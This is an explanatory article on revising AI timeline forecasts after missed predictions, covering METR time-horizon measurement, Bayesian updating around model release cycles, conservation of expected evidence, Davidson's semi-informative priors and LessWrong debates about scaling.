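# Revising AI timelines after missed forecasts: release cycles and trend extrapolation

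## Timelines, missed forecasts and model releases

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a company's programmers or matching human experts at nearly everything. Forecasters usually publish smaller predictions alongside the main one, for example a benchmark score by December or a particular product by next summer. These can be checked soon after they are made, and some turn out to be wrong.

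Suppose the best public AI model scores well below the forecast for the year, and a developer is about to release a major new model. The forecaster can move her date for advanced AI later at once, wait for the new model before deciding, or leave the date alone because a few weak months tell her little about an event that is still years off. People who follow AI closely disagree about which of these is right, and some have moved their dates one way and then back within a year. In January 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* to explain why expectations had slipped later. By July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he thought the earlier recording might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because opinion had reversed while he was finishing it.

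### Median, most likely year and scenario date

Because nobody knows when the event will happen, a timeline is best given as a probability distribution over future years. For example, at the end of 2026 a forecaster might put 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spread the other 47% thinly over later years. Her most likely single year, the mode, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. She can therefore call 2027 the most likely year while being 80% confident that the event will not happen that year, and thinking that it will probably not happen before 2030.

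Published timelines have the same lopsided shape. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave dates for the automation of coding at AI companies. Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on its happening by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 10% date is less than three years before his median, while his 90% date is more than forty years after it. Daniel Kokotajlo's three dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, a much narrower range but still with a longer gap after the median than before it. The shape is lopsided because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen very late. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, growth in computing power and human labour also slows further into the future, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

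A detailed scenario needs a date for each event, but those dates need not be anyone's median forecast. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that its timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the team explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

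Confusing different types of forecast figures can suggest a delay where there was none or exaggerate a real one. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared its old most likely year with a newer figure of another type. The newer figure was the output of a computer model with every input fixed at its median value. That output can differ a good deal from the median of many simulated runs, let alone from the mode (the most likely year).

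### AGI, Automated Coder and full AI R&D automation

Two forecasters with different dates may be forecasting different events. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, is the most common label and the least precise. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan from the valley for the climb through the cloud, but once inside they cannot tell at which step they entered it. Ord prefers to forecast when AI will cause changes on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this either. Ord agreed that it was vague, but replied that precise definitions also have drawbacks. If the milestone is AI that can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, the forecast may depend on the last few jobs, which people may keep doing for legal reasons that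 matter little more widely.

The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. Its Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group uses "AGI", as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

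Most people place full AI R&D automation between the two. It means AI that can do all the research and engineering that produces better AI. This requires more than an Automated Coder, because the work also includes choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Wiblin points out that most people at AI companies are not software engineers, so free and instant code might speed up research only modestly before something else limited it.

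The dates for these milestones can also move separately. Kokotajlo's August 2026 median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. He gave an even chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a milestone similar to full R&D automation, would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the likely year for that researcher milestone up to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, while their chances of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later, so whether the commenter has "shorter timelines" than Lifland depends on the milestone.

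### Three kinds of miss

People say that a forecast "failed" in at least three situations, and the evidence in each is different.

In the plainest kind of miss, the forecast event does not happen. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of January 2027. If none exists by then, that is what he expected, but it would be a serious failure for someone who had been 90% sure there would be one. A forecast's conditions also matter, since Lifland and colleagues assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and their forecast would not apply if there were a deliberate pause.

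More often the miss concerns a leading indicator, a measurement that forecasters watch because they think it rises ahead of the event. The indicator can come in below the forecast, as it did when Lifland and colleagues scored *AI 2027* against events in August 2026 and found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It can also come in above the forecast. Early in 2026 a researcher at METR, a Berkeley group that tests AI models, forecast the year's progress in software engineering and reported a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. Both are near-term misses, meaning that a prediction about an early, checkable step was wrong in either direction. A model release can disappoint the public without being a near-term miss. GPT-5 was widely seen as a flop in 2025, but Wiblin notes that it was right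 on the existing trend.

Suppose a company promises a model for the autumn and releases it the following spring. If the delay happened because the model turned out weak, it is relevant to AI timelines. But the company may equally have been short of chips or wanted more time for safety tests, in which case the delay is evidence about the company's schedule more than about what AI can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

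The indicator forecasters cite most is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, not by how long the model runs. A model that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script; another, rated at 56 minutes, is to infer conversion rules from examples and write a program that converts data from one format to another; an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience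 to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts do not raise much. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

For each agent METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%, so p is 50% when t equals h. This makes h the agent's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

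The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first time horizon estimates for the model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two points implies about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for this model the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter. Its 50% horizon was a record when METR published it, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. A forecaster who had predicted "the time horizon" without giving the success rate could therefore have counted the forecast as either right or wrong.

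A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any single task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, then rated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimates depend on which tasks it uses and whom it times. When METR expanded its set to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, though the model had not changed. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them; the other lengths are estimates. The professionals it timed also started each task without prior context. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long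 as the people who maintained the code, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a day's work for an employee who knows the code. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Even perfectly measured time horizons would not be enough to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland and colleagues, who built their forecasting model around METR's figures, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

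### Training methods and the main releases

Developers have improved their models in two main ways since 2023. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. RL works best where a computer can check the answers, so models improved first at mathematics and programming. Developers used RL to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more computing time per question, so their advantage over earlier models came partly from thinking longer and partly from thinking better.

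Most of the later argument depends on the releases below. The 50% time horizons for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The other three come from METR's January 2026 table, which predates a correction METR made in March.

- March 2023: GPT-4 (OpenAI), about 4 minutes.
- September 2024: o1 (OpenAI), the first reasoning model, in preview; about 40 minutes for the full version of December.
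- December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, and releases it in April 2025; about 2 hours.
- August 2025: GPT-5 (OpenAI), about 3.5 hours.
- November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), about 5 hours.
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI).

A model's date depends on which event is used. Lee dates o1 to December 2024 because he counts from the full release, and o3 has two dates four months apart. METR logs the day it adds a model to its chart, which for Claude Opus 4.5 was 19 December 2025. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some models.

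A product-cycle low is the late part of the gap between two major releases, when the best public model is at its oldest. The longest gap on this list was the eighteen months from GPT-4 to o1, so the summer of 2024 was such a low, although OpenAI released a smaller update, GPT-4o, in between. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. During a product-cycle low, an outsider may therefore be judging the pace of progress from a model that its developer has already surpassed.

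## How much a miss should move a forecast

A miss is evidence of slow progress only if it was more likely under slow progress than under fast progress. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation, shows how strong that evidence is.

Let A and B be two hypotheses about the pace of AI progress, and let E be what the forecaster has just seen. Her revised probabilities are:

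P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

P(B | E) = P(B) × P(E | B) / P(E)

P(A) is her prior, the probability she gave A beforehand. P(E | A) is how probable the observation was if A is true. P(A | E) is her posterior, the probability she should give A now. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the observation:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

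The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the observation was about as probable under A as under B, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, even if the news was disappointing. Two forecasters who agree on the ratio can still disagree afterwards if they started with different odds.

### A quiet period with and without a release due

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to fast progress, 0.5 to steady progress and 0.2 to slow progress. Six months go by without a large jump in the best public scores. How much she should change these probabilities depends on whether she had reason to expect a major model release in those six months.

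| Progress | Prior | Chance of no jump, model due | Posterior | Chance of no jump, none due | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Slow | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Multiplying each prior by the chance of no jump gives 0.12, 0.40 and 0.19, which add up to 0.71. Dividing each product by 0.71 makes them sum to 1 and gives the first set of posteriors. The probability of fast progress falls by almost half, compared with about one percentage point over the same six months when no major model was due.

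Her timeline moves less than these figures suggest. Suppose she gives an Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving within five years if progress is fast, 50% if it is steady and 10% if it is slow. Her overall probability starts at 54%. After the miss, it falls to 46% if a major model was due and to 53% if none was.

A quiet period is therefore evidence only to the extent that a jump could have been seen in it. If r is the chance that a major model comes out during the period, and d is the chance that such a model would show a visible jump, the chance of seeing no jump is 1 − r × d. The table's values of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 assume that r is 1 and that d is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 for the three hypotheses. If r were one half, the probability of fast progress would fall from 0.30 to about 0.25. A benchmark on which models already score nearly full marks also weakens the evidence, because even a much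 better model could not show a jump on it, which lowers d.

Forecasters can also easily count one quiet period many times. When no model was due, the likelihood ratio of fast to slow is 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93. Someone who reads a dozen disappointing benchmark tables during those months and treats each as fresh evidence of this strength will multiply her odds by 0.93 twelve times, and end up about as pessimistic as if a major model had come out and failed to impress. But the tables all describe the same ageing model, so the twelfth adds almost nothing to the first.

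A large jump would have changed her forecast more than its absence did. When a model was due, the chance of a large jump was 0.6 under fast progress and 0.05 under slow, so seeing one would have multiplied the odds of fast against slow by 12, while seeing none divided them by about 2.4. This is because she initially gave a jump only a 29% chance overall, and the less likely of two outcomes has to change her estimate more.

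### Conservation of expected evidence

That last point is an instance of a general rule called conservation of expected evidence. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely one is to hold it. In the example, a jump would raise her five-year probability of an Automated Coder to 73%, and its absence would lower it to 46%. The weighted average is 0.29 × 73% + 0.71 × 46%, or 54%, which equals her starting estimate. If the average were higher, she would already have grounds to raise her estimate.

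The rule allows people to predict which way they will change their minds, though many think it forbids this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in a 2023 essay on changing beliefs about AI risk. Someone about to read an election result is 99% sure that a candidate has won. She should expect a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one point, to 100%, and a 1% chance that it will fall by ninety-nine points, to zero, which makes the average change zero.

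The rule also limits how far forecasters can expect their probabilities to move. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 but thinks there is an even chance that the next model's release will raise her estimate to 20%. Those cases alone would bring her average future estimate to at least 10%, which contradicts the 5%. In general, as Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think there is more than a one-in-x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. So she should think there is at most a one-in-four chance that her estimate will ever reach 20%.

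Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a chance of about 8% once such AI exists. But when he imagined seeing a machine that surpassed humans in science and strategy, he expected he would put the chance of catastrophe well above 8%. His 5% was therefore already too low, and he could correct it before such a machine existed.

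He thinks the usual cause is that a future model feels abstract until it arrives. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She expects to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today she says 18%. But when she meets such a model, she is shaken and says 50%. Had she known she would react this way, her answer today would have been 42%. The mistake could also cost her money. Because she expects to put the chance at 20% if GPT-6 is that capable, she would promise to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 in that case. She would then have to sell it for $30 when she thinks it is worth $50.

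This example is about catastrophe, but timeline forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a forecaster says that a much better model would shorten her median by six months, then shortens it by three years when one appears. Either she has learned something she did not foresee, or she had not seriously imagined such a model beforehand.

The rule only covers future opinions that a forecaster would endorse. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that he will think a crash far more likely once he is on the plane, but he has no reason to adopt that estimate on the ground. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that launch-day demonstrations excite her for a week can discount that excitement. Carlsmith says deciding which opinions qualify is a judgement call, though he generally trusts his later self on the future of AI because he will have seen more by then.

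Carlsmith also suggests checking a longer record of updates. People should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, since they think it is true. Someone who gives 10% to AGI by 2030 should therefore expect that figure to fall most of the time. If it has risen after each of the last four releases, they have probably been underestimating what the releases would show. There are exceptions, including one that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A boatman is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead and thinks one waterfall in ten is deadly, so he puts his chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. He expects to pass that point without seeing a sign, so he expects his estimate to rise even though he thinks he will survive, but it should rise only to 10%, not to 50%.

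### "I will update after the next model"

A forecaster who says she will wait for the next release may only mean that she is postponing a decision. If a major model is due in three months and she is choosing between careers, she can sensibly wait for it. But a coming release is no reason to ignore the evidence she already has. Bayes' theorem gives the same result whichever piece of evidence she takes first, provided she judges each in light of the others. If a long-awaited model has just disappointed, her probability should already be 46%, even if another model is on the way.

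A forecaster who would raise her probability if the next model makes a large jump must also lower it if the model doesn't. Suppose she is at 54% and sees a 29% chance of a large jump. She plans to go to 73% if it happens, and otherwise to stay at 54% and wait for the following model. Her average future probability is then 0.29 × 73% + 0.71 × 54%, or about 60%. If she expects to respond like that, she should say 60% now. If she thinks 54% is right and would still go to 73% after a jump, she has to drop to about 46% without one. Carlsmith complains that some people worried about AI make the same mistake, accepting early evidence that they are right but staying just as confident when it fails to appear.

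The promise is easier to check if she writes down beforehand which results would move her and by how much, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did before GPT-5. Otherwise she can decide what counted as a jump after seeing the results. An exchange on the forum LessWrong in early 2023 shows the difficulty. A commenter called LGS predicted that GPT-4 would work out how many times a circle and a triangle can cross, but would fail a harder question about the wet trail left by a melting ice cube on a swinging string. When GPT-4 came out, LGS reported that both predictions were right and asked another commenter, Veedrac, whether this meant longer timelines. Veedrac, who had offered to bet on a larger set of such questions, wanted to try more of them before judging. That was reasonable, since two questions are a tiny sample, but neither had said in advance how many failures would mean longer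 timelines.

### Shortening at releases and lengthening between them

LGS then complained more broadly that people on LessWrong shorten their timelines when a model impresses them but never announce that one was less impressive than they expected. LGS thought this violated conservation of expected evidence, which LGS took to mean, roughly, that one should be equally likely to revise a forecast in either direction.

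Veedrac replied that updates only have to average out to zero, and that even perfectly calibrated people should expect "shortening updates around releases and lengthening updates around non-releases". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance each month that a major model will come out. If one does, her probability of AGI by 2030 rises by 4.5 percentage points, and if none does, it falls by half a point. Her expected change is 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, even though her timeline lengthens slightly in most months. Someone who saw her forecasts only in release weeks would think her timeline always gets shorter.

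On these numbers, a release takes ten months on average. She loses 4.5 points over the nine months without one and regains them when the model arrives. A longer gap leaves her with a later timeline than she began with. If the model arrives in the eighteenth month, the same gap as between GPT-4 and o1, she loses 8.5 points and regains 4.5. Her timeline should end up later, because she had thought such a long wait unlikely.

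Veedrac described gradually moving their most likely date later over a long period, until developments around GPT-4 suggested that the original estimate had been about right.

LGS accepted the general point but answered that it did not apply to GPT-4, because everyone following the subject had expected the model around February 2023 and it came out roughly on time. The only news was therefore how good the model was compared with expectations.

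Both are right about different cases. If the date is uncertain, a release rules out a longer delay, so its arrival alone can justify a shorter timeline. If everyone knows the date, neither the months without a release nor the arrival itself should change anyone's timeline. A forecaster who expected a model in February, got it in March and found it as good as she had predicted has no reason to change her timeline. If she shortens it anyway, LGS's complaint applies.

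It is harder to establish whether people on LessWrong really update in only one direction. LGS gave the example of self-driving cars, recalling that around 2015 and 2016 it was common knowledge that truck drivers would lose their jobs within three to five years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remembered much more caution among the people he knew. In 2016 he gave about a 60% chance that a driverless ride-hailing service would operate in around ten large American cities by mid-2023, and he had made bets on it at even odds. He could show what he had believed because he had recorded a probability, but for most of the people LGS had in mind, nobody can now tell whether they failed to change their minds or never held the belief.

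### What passing time does

A forecast can also change just because the event has not happened yet. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone is certain AGI will arrive within ten years and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. Her median is the start of 2031, five years away. If there is still no AGI two years later, she rules out 2026 and 2027 and spreads her probability evenly over the remaining eight years. Her median is now the start of 2032, which is a year later than before but only four years away.

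A journalist could truthfully report that she had pushed back her forecast, even though what happened was what she had thought most likely. At the start she was 80% sure that two years would pass without AGI, so she was also 80% sure that her median would move to 2032. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. If AGI had arrived in the first two years, its date would have been 2027 on average. The average of all her possible dates is 0.2 × 2027 + 0.8 × 2032 = 2031, the date she began with.

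Her result depends on her certainty that AGI will come by 2036. Another forecaster might give AGI a fixed 13% chance of arriving each year, with no final date. His median also starts about five years away, in 2031, but it stays about five years away for as long as AGI hasn't arrived. After two years without AGI, his median has moved to 2033.

A third forecaster also believes in a fixed yearly chance but does not know what it is. For her, each year without AGI is also evidence that the chance is low. If she starts with a one-in-six chance for the first year and has little confidence in that estimate, two years without AGI lower it to one in eight, and her median wait grows from five years to seven.

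| View at the start of 2026 | Chance in the next year | Median date | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time until 2036 | 10% → 12.5% | 2031 → 2032 | 5 → 4 years |
| Fixed yearly chance, known | 13% → 13% | 2031 → 2033 | 5 → 5 years |
| Fixed yearly chance, unknown | 17% → 12.5% | 2031 → 2035 | 5 → 7 years |

All three forecasters began with the same median and saw the same thing, but after two years their medians are up to three years apart. To find out how far a disappointing model moved someone's timeline, we first have to subtract the shift that passing time alone would have caused. If the forecaster in the first row moves her median from 2031 to 2034 over those two years, one year of the shift comes from passing time and two from evidence.

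Published forecasts rarely have a firm end date, and a long tail can make the median jump. Suppose the earlier forecaster, who gave 2027 a 20% chance and had her median in 2030, put 6% on 2031 and 5% on 2032. If 2027 passes without the event, which she thought 80% likely, her median moves back two years, to 2032.

### Davidson's estimate from failure alone

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, works out what the third forecaster's reasoning implies for AGI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since received only a yearly note on how much work and computing power has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what chance that person should give to AGI by 2036.

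Davidson treats each year as a trial that might have produced AGI, and starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its past record alone. The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it would also have given a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research, and ambitious projects hardly ever succeed so fast.

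His own version allows a lower starting point. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next is:

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v sets how firmly the forecaster holds her first estimate. When v is very large, n/v stays close to zero and the chance barely changes, as in the second row of the table. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, as in the third row, where N = 6.

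Under this formula, a long record of failure can have little effect on a forecast that started low. Davidson's central value for the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 300, which falls by less than a fifth, to 1 in 364, after 64 failures. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut the chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised that it hadn't arrived after 64 years. On Davidson's figures, the chance of AGI within the following sixteen years is about 4%, compared with about 5% if there had been no failures. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arrival by 2036, and that anyone whose estimate is well below 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard to build from the outset.

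Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials. Davidson repeats the calculation with each trial defined as a given percentage increase in either the total work done by researchers or the computing power used for the largest systems. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with the first definition and 15% with the second, because he expected both quantities to grow quickly, which means more trials in the years ahead. By the same logic, a year without AGI is stronger evidence that AGI is hard if companies greatly increased their computing power that year than if they kept it constant.

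Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) uses diagrams to explain Davidson's model, which treats research as a series of attempts that each succeed or fail. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* called the approach useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. He grants that research is not really a series of separate attempts, but argues that his results come from his inputs and would change little under a different model. Those inputs are much harder to defend. He based the chance of success in the first year on comparisons such as eleven ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to achieve. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak and says that reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

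Davidson combined several versions of the model and arrived at 8% for AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He meant this as a prior, to be revised with the evidence the isolated observer lacked. The model cannot represent the first-row forecaster's belief that AGI will come by a certain date. It also leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI or how quickly they are improving, which Davidson acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence. Two more years without AGI would lower his yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 366. A forecaster who moves her median by several years over such a period must be relying on what AI systems did in that time.

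## The 2024 case for longer timelines and the replies

About a year after GPT-4 came out, the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote on LessWrong that his timelines were lengthening. He had long doubted that developers could reach AGI by scaling up large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he saw the past year as evidence for that view.

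People with very short timelines had hinted vaguely at coming developments, but these had not appeared. Techniques meant to get more out of GPT-4 had added little, including asking it to reason step by step ("chain of thought"), giving it an external memory and letting it read much longer texts. New models had also never done better than predicted by the scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that use the computing power and data used in training to estimate a model's error in predicting text. He concluded that only computing power and data mattered, and guessed that developers had room to increase computing power about a thousandfold and data about tenfold.

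He found it curious that GPT-4 could outdo most people in many ways while AgentGPT, a tool that ran the model in a loop to pursue a goal by itself, was so bad. A big question for him was whether GPT-5 would suddenly make AgentGPT work. He thought GPT-5 was close, so he conceded that his conclusion might be premature.

He did not expect progress to stop. He thought only one obstacle might remain before superintelligence, and that the idea that removed it could come at any time. His view resembles that of the forecaster who gives AGI a fixed chance each year. A year of disappointing products could lower his confidence in scaling, but it gave him little evidence about when someone would have the missing idea.

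### Whether staying on the trend is enough

One commenter asked whether the surprise about GPT-4 was that the scaling laws had held at all. Many people had expected them to fail before models became so capable, and the pace they implied was already the extreme one that people with short timelines were worried about. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that by then the laws had held over more than ten orders of magnitude, and that nobody knew of a reason they would stop holding.

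His reply makes GPT-4 less surprising, but it gives no reason to expect the scaling laws to fail over the next thousandfold increase. The two disagreed about what a model on the trend would be able to do. A scaling law cannot settle this because it predicts a model's error on text, not whether the model can finish a week's work.

A year of progress on the trend is therefore evidence only against the views of people who expected faster progress. Gietelink Oldenziel insisted that such people existed, but allowed that they might have been limited to his corner of Twitter. Another commenter said that anyone who had expected the world to end by 2026 had good reason to lengthen their timeline. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he had never expected that and had bet against people who did.

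At least one very early forecast is on record. In 2023 a LessWrong user called the gears to ascension predicted that long-awaited breakthroughs would start working within three to twelve months. Jessica Taylor's list *2023 in AI predictions* gave this a deadline of March 2024. The user later admitted to being wrong about the timing and guessed one to four more years. People who expected AGI in the 2030s had no such prediction to retract, because their dates had not yet arrived.

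### The threshold argument

In the thread's most substantial reply, a commenter agreed that agents did not yet work but denied that this meant they were far off. The commenter argued that no surrounding software can keep a chatbot on track if it understands too little about its task, but that a slightly better chatbot might need only trivial software. The commenter compared this to the often subtle difference between people who can solve a technical problem by searching the web and people who cannot.

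To see how a small improvement could have this effect, suppose a job has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of jobs. At 95% it will finish about 8%, and at 99% about 61%. A customer who tried the first two agents would call both useless, although the second makes half as many mistakes as the first.

Gietelink Oldenziel partly agreed, as he too thought that surrounding software had barely improved on what the underlying model could do. The commenter pointed out that people who expected AGI soon through scaling could accept this too. Their view depended on whether existing chatbots were already close to working autonomously and being of some use in AI research. If so, a modest amount of further scaling might be enough, and its success would make another tenfold or hundredfold increase affordable.

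He then asked what AI research was for if scaling was all that mattered. Nathan Helm-Burger answered that scaling only had to produce agents good enough to help with research. Large numbers of them could then search for better training methods, and models trained with those methods would do better research. Another reply added that such agents might think about a hundred times faster than people, so they could soon find ideas that would otherwise take decades. This argument doesn't require an LLM itself to become superintelligent, which was the step Gietelink Oldenziel found hardest to believe.

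On the threshold argument, agents would have failed in 2024 whether the threshold was one model away or ten, so their failure is weak evidence about how far away it is. But for the same reason, the argument gives no grounds for thinking that the threshold is near. People could also repeat the argument after every disappointing model, so those who use it should specify when they would give it up.

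A commenter in the thread estimated that the largest training runs then cost about $100 million, and that the available text, used repeatedly, would be enough for runs of up to about $100 billion. The commenter predicted that if no autonomous agents appeared before runs reached that size, investors would stop funding larger ones until better chips made them cheaper. Gietelink Oldenziel had allowed for the same thousandfold increase. Both sides could therefore have agreed that useful agents appearing within that range would support short timelines, and that their absence at the end of it would be strong evidence for longer ones.

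### How far to move back if pretraining has stalled

A similar dispute began in mid-2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a short LessWrong post by Noah, argued that many people had shortened their timelines because larger pretraining runs kept beating expectations. But GPT-4.5, trained with nearly ten times the computing power of GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 3 had both underwhelmed many users. Noah thought that people who concluded from this that pretraining had stalled should lengthen their timelines substantially, and that few had.

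Noah based this on the assumption that if an observation moves someone's forecast by some amount, its absence should move the forecast back by the same amount. Under conservation of expected evidence, the less likely outcome has to move the forecast further, so the two shifts need not be equal. A disappointing GPT-4.5 also does not cancel the success of GPT-4, because they are separate observations and the abilities that GPT-4 gained are still there.

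A commenter restated this last point, arguing that pretraining only has to produce a model that RL can then make good enough to automate AI research, so it does not have to scale forever. Noah partly accepted this and agreed that nobody should return fully to their views from before the scaling successes, but still thought the correction should be large.

Both can be right, depending on how far AI still is from AGI. Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster puts AI at 10 on a scale where AGI is 100, and expects it to gain 5 points a year, so she forecasts AGI in 2037. Over the next four years AI gains 10 points a year instead and reaches 50 in 2023, so she moves her date to 2028. If the pace then drops back to 5 points a year, her new date is 2033. That is five years later than her 2023 forecast, but still four years earlier than her original one because of the four years of fast progress.

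If AI that can automate AI research is at 70 on the same scale, the slowdown matters less. She would have expected that milestone in 2025 at the faster pace and expects it in 2027 at the slower one. So the closer someone thinks the threshold is, the less they need to change their forecast after a stall.

Another commenter questioned whether GPT-4.5 showed a stall. By their estimates, the largest training systems of 2024 had about 14 times the computing power of those that trained the original GPT-4, and systems planned for 2028 to 2030 would have 1,700 to 3,500 times as much. GPT-4.5 was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4, but people were disappointed because they compared it with newer models, some of which had probably used about a third of its computing power. The commenter thought that disappointment with a threefold increase was weak evidence about the effect of the 120-fold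 to 250-fold increase planned after 2024.

GPT-4.5 was also not a reasoning model. The commenter said that the usual servers had too little memory to run such a large model through long chains of reasoning at a practical cost, and that server racks with about nine times as much memory were only just arriving. A developer could therefore have had a better pretrained model but no way yet to show what RL would add to it. These figures are an outsider's guesses about undisclosed training runs, but they are enough to show that GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception did not prove that pretraining had stopped yielding gains.

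A commenter who sided with Noah raised a harder problem with the case for short timelines. In 2020 that case was that larger models would automatically be better. By 2025 progress also depended on training after pretraining, which nobody had shown would scale as reliably. RL had often been unstable and hard to apply to more complex tasks. Even if the newer methods worked well, the older scaling laws were no longer a good reason to expect them to keep working.

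### Forecasts that nobody wrote down

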